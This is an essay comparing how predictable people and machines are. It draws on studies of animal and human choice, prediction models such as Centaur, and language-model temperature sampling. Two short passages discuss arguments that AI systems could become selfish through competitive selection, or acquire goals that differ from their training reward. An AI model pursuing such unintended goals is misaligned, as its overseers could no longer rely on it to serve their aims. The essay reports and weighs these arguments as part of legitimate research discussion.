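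They concluded that the fly's brain contains a largely deterministic process that is very sensitive to its starting state, like the number rule in which a tiny error soon ruined the forecast. They tried to imitate the flies with a computer model made of three linked nonlinear parts, but it failed to match the look of the recordings and their nonlinearity at the same time. They reject what they call the "robot-hypothesis", the view that brains turn input into output with some added noise. But a robot could also have the kind of process they propose, and they recommend that designers of artificial agents build in a similar source of spontaneous behaviour. They also suggest that selection tuned the process in flies to make them hard to predict, or good at searching, though the experiment doesn't test this because nothing was chasing the flies.

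Flies in a blank drum may also be much less predictable than flies with something to look at. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (2013), Censi, Straw and colleagues found that a single feature of what a freely flying fruit fly sees can explain 93% of its turning decisions.

### Loss aversion in people and monkeys

Most biases that psychologists study are not erratic. One is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Brennan and Lo use the term for a related tendency to play safe with gains and gamble with losses. Over two decades of classroom surveys at MIT's business school, the vast majority of students have preferred a sure $240,000 to a 25% chance of $1 million. Almost all have also preferred a 75% chance of losing $1 million to a sure loss of $750,000. Together these choices leave them $10,000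 worse off on average than the opposite pair would. The money was imaginary, and the students didn't show the pattern with smaller sums.

Brennan and Lo trace this tendency to the relation between wealth and offspring. Below some minimum of wealth, an animal can't reproduce at all, and above some higher level, extra wealth brings no more offspring. If a sure loss would take an animal below the minimum, gambling can't leave it with fewer offspring than accepting the loss would.

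If selection produced such biases long ago, related species may share them. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* summarises experiments in which capuchins traded metal tokens for food with two people. In some respects, the monkeys chose sensibly. When researchers halved the price of apple and cut the monkeys' budget from 12 tokens to 9 or 10 to compensate, all three monkeys that took part bought more apple.

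In the main experiments, five monkeys chose between two traders. Each trader displayed one or two pieces of apple and sometimes added or removed a piece before handing over the food. When the amount varied, the monkey was equally likely to receive one piece or two.

| First trader | Second trader | Trades with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
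| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

In the second and third rows, both traders gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys avoided the one who took apple away. The researchers also argued that losses mattered more to the monkeys than gains. In the third row, a monkey's only reason to prefer the first trader was its dislike of a sure loss, L. In the second row, its reasons were a half chance of a loss and a half chance of a gain, G. The preference was stronger in the third row (79%) than in the second (71%), which suggests that L is greater than L/2 + G/2, and therefore that L is greater than G. That difference is small, and it comes from five animals.

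Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) disputed the explanation. After three experiments with monkeys and people, they attributed the original results to differences in how long the food took to arrive. Such a delay fits the third row well, since removing a piece takes time and only one trader did it. The fit is less obvious for the second row, where both traders altered the dish half the time.

Whichever explanation is right, the monkeys gave up almost no food. In the first row, where the second trader gave more food on average, they chose him 87% of the time even though he sometimes removed a piece. They were also fairly predictable, since someone who had noticed their preference in the third experiment could have forecast about four trades in five.

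Other animals do make choices that leave them with less food. Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonhuman gamblers*, describe a task in which rats choose between a small portion that always comes and a large one that comes only sometimes. If the large portion is five times the size, it is worth choosing only when it arrives more than one time in five, but rats often keep choosing it at worse odds. One proposed reason is that a light flashes whether or not the food arrives, and the flash becomes rewarding in itself.

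The evidence from monkeys is mixed. In *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses*, two rhesus monkeys avoided risk with gains and took risks with losses, like the business students. However, *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* reports four experiments in which capuchins learned the prices of different foods but, unlike people, did not come to prefer the expensive ones. Perhaps the human bias depends on growing up among shops and advertisements.

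### Where the evolutionary reply is weak

The blogger Fish was right that DNA is not a complete blueprint of behaviour, and much of what people do depends on learning and culture. Selection may explain why people like sweet things, but not why one person takes sugar in tea and her neighbour doesn't. An evolutionary account of the desire for sex doesn't explain why contraception is common in one country and rare in another. Defenders of the reply can say that selection also produced the ability to learn, but they would then have to add each person's history to the explanation.

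Evolutionary explanations are also easy to fit to behaviour after the fact. In the valley example, the best split was 70/30, 90/10 or all in one place, depending on how many offspring the animals had at the failed site. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for our ancestors, so Brennan and Lo's model can accommodate both people who match probabilities and people who don't. They present this flexibility as an advantage because experiments have found both, but it also makes the model hard to refute. They support their account with reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, which would be surprising if the habit came only from human culture. However, the finding that nursery children match less than any older group counts against the idea that people are born matching.

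A more basic problem with the evolutionary reply is that similar processes can produce things that aren't equally predictable. Selection shaped both the male house fly's pursuit, which simple models reproduce very accurately, and the female's evasion, which seems to work because the male can't predict it. Engineers likewise design both ticket machines and random number generators. The reply is a good answer to the claim that machines' behaviour has causes and people's doesn't, but it doesn't show which is easier to predict.

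### Selection compared with training

The comparison between natural selection and programming also has limits. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine these limits in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish. Hendrycks relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these conditions, but they regard them as a minimum that very different processes can satisfy.

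In nature, variation is mostly small and unplanned, and inheritance runs mainly from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, can foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and copy ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich compare this with breeding domestic animals. A breeder may choose the most docile animals, so docility survives, and competition between breeders need not produce aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous in the way he fears.

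They are writing about selection among many systems, whereas training usually adjusts a single neural network. But training, like selection, has no foresight. It strengthens whatever improves the score on the examples, so it can produce the equivalent of a sweet tooth. Halpern's imagined cat recogniser, with its single lit pixel, would follow a cue that had accompanied success in the past, just as the person drinking sweetened coffee does.

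Unlike natural selection, training is run by people, who choose the examples and the measure of success and can test the finished network. If they find that it relies on the pixel, they can change the pictures and train it again. Nobody chose reproduction as the measure of success for humans, and nobody retrains the couple who use contraception. This supports Fish's view that people can correct a machine that goes wrong, provided they notice the fault in time and still control the machine.

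### Irrational, or aiming at something else

The argument's fourth step, that people often choose irrationally, assumes that someone knows what those people are aiming at. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argues that nobody can work this out from behaviour alone. It divides a person into a reward function, which gives the value to that person of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

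For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. Suppose Clara eats the cashews whenever there is a bowl on the table. All of these explanations fit:

| What Clara wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To avoid eating the nuts | She plans sensibly but gives in to temptation |
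| Exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
| The opposite of what she does | She always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | She acts in a fixed way, whatever she wants |

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what Clara would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help. An observer could predict everything she will do and still not know whether any of it is irrational.

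When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Clara's behaviour, and the last three contain little else. The first, which most people would believe, must describe her wishes and her weaknesses separately, so it is probably longer. It also has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which Clara wants the opposite and her planner reverses everything she wants. This argument is less secure than their short proof because it depends on using a reasonable programming language, and they admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

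A machine that tried to help Clara by pursuing any goal that fitted her behaviour might fall short of her real goals by at least half the maximum possible amount. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs assumptions, drawn from something other than behaviour, about what people want or how they go wrong. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

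The researchers who ran the betting task with two lights assumed that participants wanted to earn as much as possible. Most probably did, but it was no mistake for a participant who found it dull to bet on the same light hundreds of times to pay a few cents for variety. Similarly, someone who assumed that people aim to have as many children as they can would have to call everyone who uses contraception irrational.

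An observer who knows an AI system only from its behaviour faces the same uncertainty. But if the system is a classic chess program, an engineer can read in the code how it scores a position. She can't do this with Clara, or with a trained network that computes no such score.

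## Experiments and records on how predictable people are

### Mistakes that observers can forecast

Irrational choices can be easy to predict, like those of someone who spends part of every pay packet on lottery tickets. A group's irrational choices can also be easy to predict if most of its members make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme under which "200 people will be saved" and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain result. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, "400 people will die", and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would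 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain result.

If the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have answered the other version differently. Someone who predicted the certain option for the first wording and the gamble for the second would have been right about three times in four. In 2014 a large replication project, Many Labs, repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the same effect at about half the original size.

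It is less clear whether the students were irrational. David Mandel found in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect disappeared when he specified exact numbers. Read that way, the two versions describe different programmes. The forecast of the students' choices is correct whether or not they were irrational.

A clear tendency in a group may still be little help in predicting one person's choice. Tagiew and Ignatov (2014), in *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games*, reanalysed a game that people played once each at the University of Nottingham. One player could give £1.60 to each of two others, who could then give back up to £3 at half that cost to themselves. Someone who wanted only money would give nothing back. Players who answered first after the giver chose to give something in 54% of answers where they had received a gift and 25%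 where they had not. So people do return favours, but predicting that players would give only if they had received a gift would have been right for about 72 of these 112 answers, while predicting that nobody would ever give anything would have been right for about 68.

### Trying to be random

People are fairly predictable even when they try not to be. In psychology experiments, people asked to invent a series of coin tosses avoid long runs and switch between heads and tails too often. Most of the studies that Willem Wagenaar reviewed in 1972 had found this pattern. A typical participant switches about 60% of the time, so an observer who always guesses the opposite of the last toss will be right about that often.

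Tagiew and Ignatov make the stronger claim that every "random" human decision depends on earlier ones, because people's mental abilities are limited, and is therefore predictable. Training seems to weaken this dependence a good deal. In 1986 Allen Neuringer had students produce long series of two digits and showed them their scores on several statistical tests after each batch. With enough practice, their series passed the tests as well as a computer's did, although they may have contained patterns that the tests didn't measure.

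People also choose more randomly when they have an opponent. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu reported in 1992 that people who played 150 rounds of matching pennies against each other chose more randomly than people told to imitate a coin, though their choices still showed patterns. Kfir Eliaz and Ariel Rubinstein found in 2011 that in repeated play, the person trying to match the other's choice has a small advantage over the person trying to avoid a match. Neither would have an advantage if both chose at random with equal odds.

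At Bell Laboratories in the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger built a machine to exploit such patterns, and Claude Shannon built a simpler one, which he described in a memorandum of 1953. The player chose one of two options each round, and the machine won if it had guessed the choice. Shannon's machine classified each moment of the game by three facts:

1. whether the player had won or lost the round before last
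2. whether the player had then repeated the same choice or changed it
3. whether the player had won or lost the latest round

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. For each one, the machine stored whether the player had next repeated or changed their choice on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

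Suppose a player loses, changes, and loses again. The machine's memory for this situation might develop as follows:

| Occasion | Stored from earlier occasions | Machine's forecast | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Random guess | Changes |
| Second | Changed | Random guess | Changes |
| Third | Changed, changed | Will change | Changes |
| Fourth | Changed, changed | Will change | Repeats |
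| Fifth | Changed, repeated | Random guess | Repeats |

The machine is right on the third occasion and wrong on the fourth, then goes back to guessing until the player settles into another habit. It has no information about what the player wants or thinks.

Hagelbarger's version won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people at the laboratory, or 53.3%. That is far too many wins to be luck, but the advantage is small, and any player could have removed it by tossing a coin to make each choice. A player who knew how Shannon's machine worked could win 75% of rounds by doing the same thing twice and then the opposite twice in each situation. This strategy beats every forecast the machine makes and half of its random guesses. The player has to keep track of eight separate histories, which is easy for another machine but hard for a person.

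### The same question, a different answer

People's choices still vary, even when the options are the same. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published an experiment in which Harvard students and members of the National Guard could stake five cents on beating a given hand at poker dice. The experimenters varied the prize and repeated the same offers over many sessions. A person with settled preferences who made no errors would refuse the bet whenever the prize was below some amount and accept it whenever the prize was above that amount. The participants instead accepted more often as the prize rose, and over a range of prizes the same person sometimes accepted a bet and sometimes refused an identical one.

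In later experiments, people shown the same pairs of gambles twice have often reversed about a quarter of their choices. Someone who knows a person's first choice can therefore expect to predict the second correctly about three-quarters of the time.

In a study published in 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested whether people answer the same question differently because they forget what they chose or make slips. They asked some questions three times in a row, after telling participants that they would do so. About seven in ten participants still varied their answers to at least one of these questions, which forgetting can hardly explain. More than a quarter also chose, at a small cost to themselves, to let a coin toss decide for them.

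Paying for a coin toss is irrational if the goal is the highest expected value. It makes more sense for someone who can't tell which gamble she prefers and wants to hedge. Participants varied their answers mostly when neither gamble was clearly better, so an observer could have forecast fairly well which questions they would answer inconsistently, but not which answers they would give. The game programs that pick at random among moves with the same score are about as predictable.

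### Forecasting choices between gambles

Until recently, researchers had too little data to find out how well a model could forecast people's choices between gambles. The largest earlier dataset covered fewer than 300 problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles for real money. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes the full collection of 13,006 problems from which these were drawn, each answered by about 16 people.

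Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast the proportion of people who would choose each gamble. Some of the networks had to follow the form of a psychological theory. In expected utility theory, people weight each payoff by its probability, but a payoff's value to them need not be proportional to the money. In prospect theory they also distort the probabilities, for example by treating a small chance as larger than it is. The researchers tested each network on problems it had not trained on, and counted how often it forecast the majority's choice:

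| Network | What it can use | Majority forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Subjective value of payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Subjective payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each, weighted to suit the problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained | Any pattern in the two gambles | 84.81% |

Tossing a coin would score about 50%. The unconstrained network did best because people value a gamble differently depending on what the other gamble offers, which the two classic theories don't allow. Those theories did worst on two kinds of problem, including those where every result of one gamble was better than every result of the other. For these, the mixture model applies a fixed probability that someone will choose the worse gamble, instead of calculating values. It predicts how many people will make this mistake, but not which people.

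These percentages are about majorities. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a model that forecasts 60% counts as correct, although a bet that any one of them will choose it would lose four times in ten. When the researchers adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its mean squared error on new decisions was 0.058, modestly better than the 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

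Newer work has improved the models' simplicity more than their accuracy. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a program to search for short formulas that fit the same collection of choices. The program rediscovered expected utility theory and a version of prospect theory that forecast the majority's choice 82.4% of the time. This is about as accurate as the 2021 prospect theory network and less accurate than the unconstrained network.

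### A language model trained on ten million choices

Those models apply only to gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They built a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices. For most tests, they trained it on 90% of the participants and had it forecast the choices of the other 10%, one at a time, from the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

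They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the choice the person actually made, averaged over all choices. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, existing models designed for particular tasks 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Since e^−0.44 is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. (This is a geometric average, and the number of options varied between experiments.)

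Centaur also did well on some tasks it had not trained on. In one, people choose repeatedly among three sources of reward. Guessing, with a probability of one third for each option, would score 1.10, and lower scores are better. The specialised model, which the researchers had fitted to a similar task with two options, scored 0.98, hardly better than guessing, while Centaur scored 0.42. People also took longer over the choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty.

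Critics have disputed the claim that Centaur works like a human mind. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four of the tasks it did best on, with parts of the text missing or altered. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the earlier choices, it still did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat an answer, and doesn't understand the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof, but noted that they had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the full text.

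This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of thought, but it does little to show that people are unpredictable. If a model can predict people's choices from their earlier choices alone, those choices contain patterns, as Shannon's machine had already shown on a smaller scale. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour without cognition, but such a model can still show that behaviour is predictable.

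The more relevant criticism, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), is that forecasting a person's next choice differs from producing a whole session of realistic choices. Suppose one of two options pays more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. People usually notice and switch after a few rounds. A rule that always forecasts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people switch rarely, but it will never switch if it has to make the choices itself.

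Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task, using choices simulated by a simple learning model in place of human data. Centaur forecast the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone, some runs never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left to benefit from what they learn, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. That conflicts with an earlier report by Binz and colleagues that Centaur earned about as much as people on the same task and explored in a similar way. On a card-sorting test it had not trained on, Centaur did worse than a specialised model even at forecasting the next choice.

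Centaur scores well partly because it is given the person's actual behaviour so far before each new forecast. Nobody has shown that it could predict an hour of someone's behaviour from the start. *SimBench* (2025), which compares language models' forecasts with the spread of people's answers, found that Centaur does worse on questions where people mostly agree and improves as their answers vary more.

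### Telling noise from patterns nobody has found

A model's errors may come from patterns it has missed or from variation that nothing in its data could explain. Researchers estimate the unexplainable part from how much people disagree when the model's input is the same. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* does this with people labelling the emotions in the same faces. If 70 people in 100 call a face afraid and 30 call it surprised, the best forecast from the face alone is "afraid", which will be right 70% of the time. This limit is called a noise ceiling. A model that is right 50% of the time is missing patterns that would improve its forecasts, but at 69% it has almost no room to improve.

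The ceiling on forecast accuracy rises if the forecaster learns more. If the 30 people who said "surprised" say it about every face with wide eyes, someone who knew this could forecast all 100 answers. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* lists imprecise measurement, differences between individuals and variation in the nervous system among the things psychologists have counted as noise. Only variation in the nervous system comes close to chance inside a person, and even that may have unrecorded causes.

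Small samples also limit how well a forecaster can score. Suppose that exactly 70% of all people would choose gamble A. The proportion choosing A will vary between samples of 16 people, so even a forecast of 70% will have a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 16, or about 0.013. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) trained a small neural network on the same gambles as Peterson and colleagues, and its error on 1,000 new problems was about 0.014. The comparison is rough, because each participant answered each problem several times and few problems divide people exactly 70 to 30. But much of the network's remaining error may come from having so few people per problem, and no theory of choice could remove that part.

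Another method compares a simple theory with a flexible model trained on a lot of data. Where only the flexible model predicts correctly, the theory is missing a real pattern. Binz and colleagues did this for an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved each one. Their starting theory, suggested by a language model, was that people pick the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

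Some choices broke the rule and looked like noise, but Centaur predicted many of them correctly. The researchers inspected these cases and found that people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of the number of approvals and the experts' reliability. On a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7, so most of what the original rule had left unexplained was predictable.

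### Where people go

Outside the laboratory, the best-known figure comes from Chaoming Song and colleagues, who reported in 2010 that people's movements are 93% predictable. They used three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed the phone mast each person was near each hour.

The researchers used the order in which each person visited places to calculate entropy, a measure of how uncertain the person's location in the next hour is to someone who knows all their earlier locations. For a typical user it was about 0.8 bits, as uncertain as a choice among 2^0.8, or about 1.7, equally likely places. They then used a theorem of information theory to convert entropy into the highest share of correct predictions that any forecaster could achieve with the same records. This limit averaged 93%, and it was below 80% for hardly anyone.

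The figure is thus an upper limit on the accuracy of forecasts, and Song and colleagues did not build a forecaster that reached it. A simple rule that guesses the user's most common location at that hour of the week is right about 70% of the time. The question is also easy, because the area around a mast may cover several square kilometres and someone who is at home at two in the morning will usually be there at three. Later researchers who left out the time people stayed in one place, and considered only where they would go next, have put the limit nearer 70%.

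### Serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have a strong reason to be unpredictable, and years of practice at it. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders examined serves in ten matches between leading male tennis players. Servers won about equally often whether they served to the receiver's left or right, as game theory requires, because a server who did better on one side should have used it more. But they switched sides too often for their choices to be random, as people do when they make up a sequence of coin tosses. Wooders and two colleagues later analysed nearly half a million serves and found that higher-ranked players came closer to the theory's predictions.

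Penalty takers do better still. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football in 2003. Each kicker has a natural side, which for a right-footed player is his own left. The proportion of kicks scored depended on both players:

| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to natural side | 70% | 93% |
| Kick to other side | 95% | 58% |

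Given these rates, the kicker is least vulnerable to being predicted if he chooses his natural side 61% of the time. Kickers chose it 60% of the time. For goalkeepers diving to that side, the calculated and actual rates were both 58%. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that a player's choice depended on his earlier ones.

An observer who always guesses the kicker's natural side is still right six times in ten, which is better than chance. But this doesn't help the goalkeeper or hurt the kicker, because about 80% of kicks go in whether the goalkeeper always dives to that side or always to the other. If he always dives to the natural side, he stops more of the kicks that go there but almost none of the others. Kickers may also find it easier than laboratory players to avoid patterns, because days or weeks usually pass between penalties.

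### What becomes of a child

Forecasts are weakest for the course of people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams received data with almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, which researchers had followed from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to forecast six outcomes for when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

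The organisers scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables scored only slightly worse. Some of the organisers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that the outcomes were hard to predict partly because of events and circumstances that the surveys had not recorded, or that happened after the last survey.

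The 93% figure for people's movements and the 5% figure for their misfortunes can't be compared directly, because they use different measures. Hit rates can be high whenever one result is much more common than the others. If 6% of families are evicted, a forecaster who says that nobody will be evicted is right 94% of the time, which is above the 93% limit for phone users, but identifies no family at risk.

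But the tasks also differ. The phone records are an hour old and show the person doing the same things many times. The family data are six years old. Each outcome may happen only once, and it often depends on employers, landlords and illness as well as the family's own choices. Phone users also don't normally try to mislead whoever holds the records, whereas a penalty taker tries to mislead the goalkeeper.

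### Whether people are unpredictable in principle

In her thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane cites the Fragile Families results to support a much stronger claim, that people and social systems are "unpredictable in principle" and that more data and computing power would not change this. She also cites work that treats this indeterminacy as what distinguishes people from artificial agents. If she is right, the argument's conclusion that people and machines differ in kind would have better support than anecdotes about surprising behaviour.

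She relies on a principle from Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, that nobody can compress a complex system without losing something, so a perfect model would have to be as complex as the system itself. She adds that people never stop changing through their dealings with others, that small differences can have large effects, and that no natural boundary separates a person from her surroundings, so a modeller can never be certain of having included everything that matters.

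Birhane accepts that someone's general behaviour may be predictable in a certain context and for a certain time, and rules out only precise prediction of specific actions. Her view is compatible with nearly all the evidence above, because Shannon's machine, Centaur and the phone records all yield probabilities or limits on predictability, and none shows for certain what a person will do next.

It also makes the claim less useful for separating people from machines. A perfect model of a whole person might have to be as complex as the person, but a forecaster who only wants to know whether that person will be home at three in the morning can ignore almost everything else about them. If someone does want every detail, Cilliers's principle doesn't rule out a model as complex as the original, such as an engineer's copy of a program or, if anyone could make one, a copy of a person.

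Birhane could reply that copying the person would not be enough, since the model would also need the person's surroundings, which have no boundary. This is her best point. But a program that talks to the public is open to its surroundings in the same way, and its engineer can't copy next week's users either. This openness, which a chess program in a sealed room lacks, makes both people and the machines that deal with them hard to predict.

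She also argues that predictions help create what they predict. Police who expect crime in a neighbourhood patrol it more and so record more crime, and a system that recommends films shapes what its users come to like. These forecasts tend to come true, unlike a forecast shown to the two-light machine. This is a good reason to distrust some reports that people are predictable, though it isn't evidence that they are unpredictable. Birhane describes a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and abandoned in 2018 after discovering that it discriminated against women. A company that rejects every applicant who gets a low score from such a tool never finds out how they would have done in the job.

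## Experiments on what language models choose and what randomness does to them

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word before it draws one, so an engineer can read the probabilities directly. Anyone who forecasts a person's choices has to estimate from outside how likely each one is. Experimenters can also turn the randomness in the model's draw up, down or off, which nobody can do with a person.

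### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score that depends on the text so far. The program then uses the temperature, T, to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard rule, which in words is:

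Probability of a token = e^(its score/T) ÷ the sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens

The program draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again for the next.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The top token's probability is therefore 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Other temperatures spread the choices differently:

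| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.32 |

At temperature zero, the program skips the random draw and always takes the top token, so its average score is 2. Raising the temperature can only lower the average, because the program then sometimes picks worse options.

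*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) puts the usual default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. A language model at its default settings therefore does not maximise even its own scores, so the second step of the argument is false of it.

At temperature zero, the program picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token could be A, with probability 60%, or B, with probability 40%. Two equally likely texts can follow A, but only one can follow B. The program picks A and produces a text with a probability of 30%, although the text beginning with B had a probability of 40%.

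### What the scores measure

A model first learns its scores by predicting text, so a high score means that a token is a likely continuation, not that acting on it would be a good idea. Suppose the three tokens above name medical treatments, and their true values to the patient are 0, 1 and 2, the reverse of their scores. Always choosing the top-scoring token gives a value of 0. Sampling at temperature 1 averages 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 2, or about 0.42, and picking evenly among the three averages 1. As in Yudkowsky's objection, noise helps only because the scores are worse than random, and reversing them before choosing the top token would give 2.

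Developers usually train a model further by rewarding certain answers, such as those that people rate highly or that a program can check. This raises the scores of tokens that led to rewarded answers. But like any trained network, the finished model doesn't have to calculate the reward when it acts.

The reward also doesn't determine what the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an AI that people train to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks from its owner, any of which would get the barn painted. The argument rests on a comparison with evolution, which left people with only a limited wish for children. In an informal online poll, about 49% of more than 1,500 people said they would not pay $1 for a million children to each carry one of their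 chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of 21,739 children of their own. The pollsters advise against taking this result seriously. The comparison also can't show how often training produces such substitute preferences in AI systems.

An AI's "highest-scoring option" can mean the most probable next word, the answer that would have earned the most reward in training, or whatever best serves a goal the system has acquired, and these can differ.

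### Temperature and accuracy

If likely tokens tend to lead to right answers, a higher temperature should make a model less accurate. La Rosa tested this on thirteen freely downloadable models, using school arithmetic problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

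At the higher temperature, the six fragile models more often gave no answer, because their text reached the length limit or ended without choosing an option. They didn't give more wrong answers. The share of texts with no answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. La Rosa had another AI model label a sample of texts without telling it the temperature. Of the Llama-3.1 texts that reached the limit, it labelled all those written at 1.3 as degenerate and all those written at 0.7 as coherent but cut short.

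Randomness is more likely to spoil a longer answer. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of derailing the text, an answer of 200 tokens has an 82% chance of avoiding this, and one of 400 tokens only 67%. Answers on the two tests are typically about these lengths, and when La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three of the models, the accuracy of all three collapsed sooner on the test with longer answers. Length can't explain why models differ, though. Different developers made Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1 from the same base model, but Hermes-3 lost only half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1, so the later stages of training must matter too.

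A simple remedy is to discard the least probable tokens before the draw. In the example with three tokens, a program that keeps the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 90% would keep the first two at temperature 1 and never draw the third. On each fragile model that La Rosa tried with such methods, the best method brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On models that stayed accurate without these methods, none of the methods improved on ordinary sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from very improbable tokens, and choosing at random among plausible ones does little harm. However, La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, and the models were small and ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

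Changing the temperature between zero and one usually makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of zero and one on 1,094 questions and found that the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in each of four recent models. But on the engineering problems in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), ministral-3's score fell from 54% at zero to 42% at one, while temperature hardly affected two Gemma 4 models.

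*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the most accurate answers in 60% of them. If temperature made no difference, each setting would come first in about a quarter, so zero seems to have an advantage. But with the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by only about two points, and some of the higher settings' wins may be due to chance. The best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

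These effects are small partly because many different texts lead to the same answer. Randomly drawing "so" instead of "therefore" changes the wording of a calculation without changing its result.

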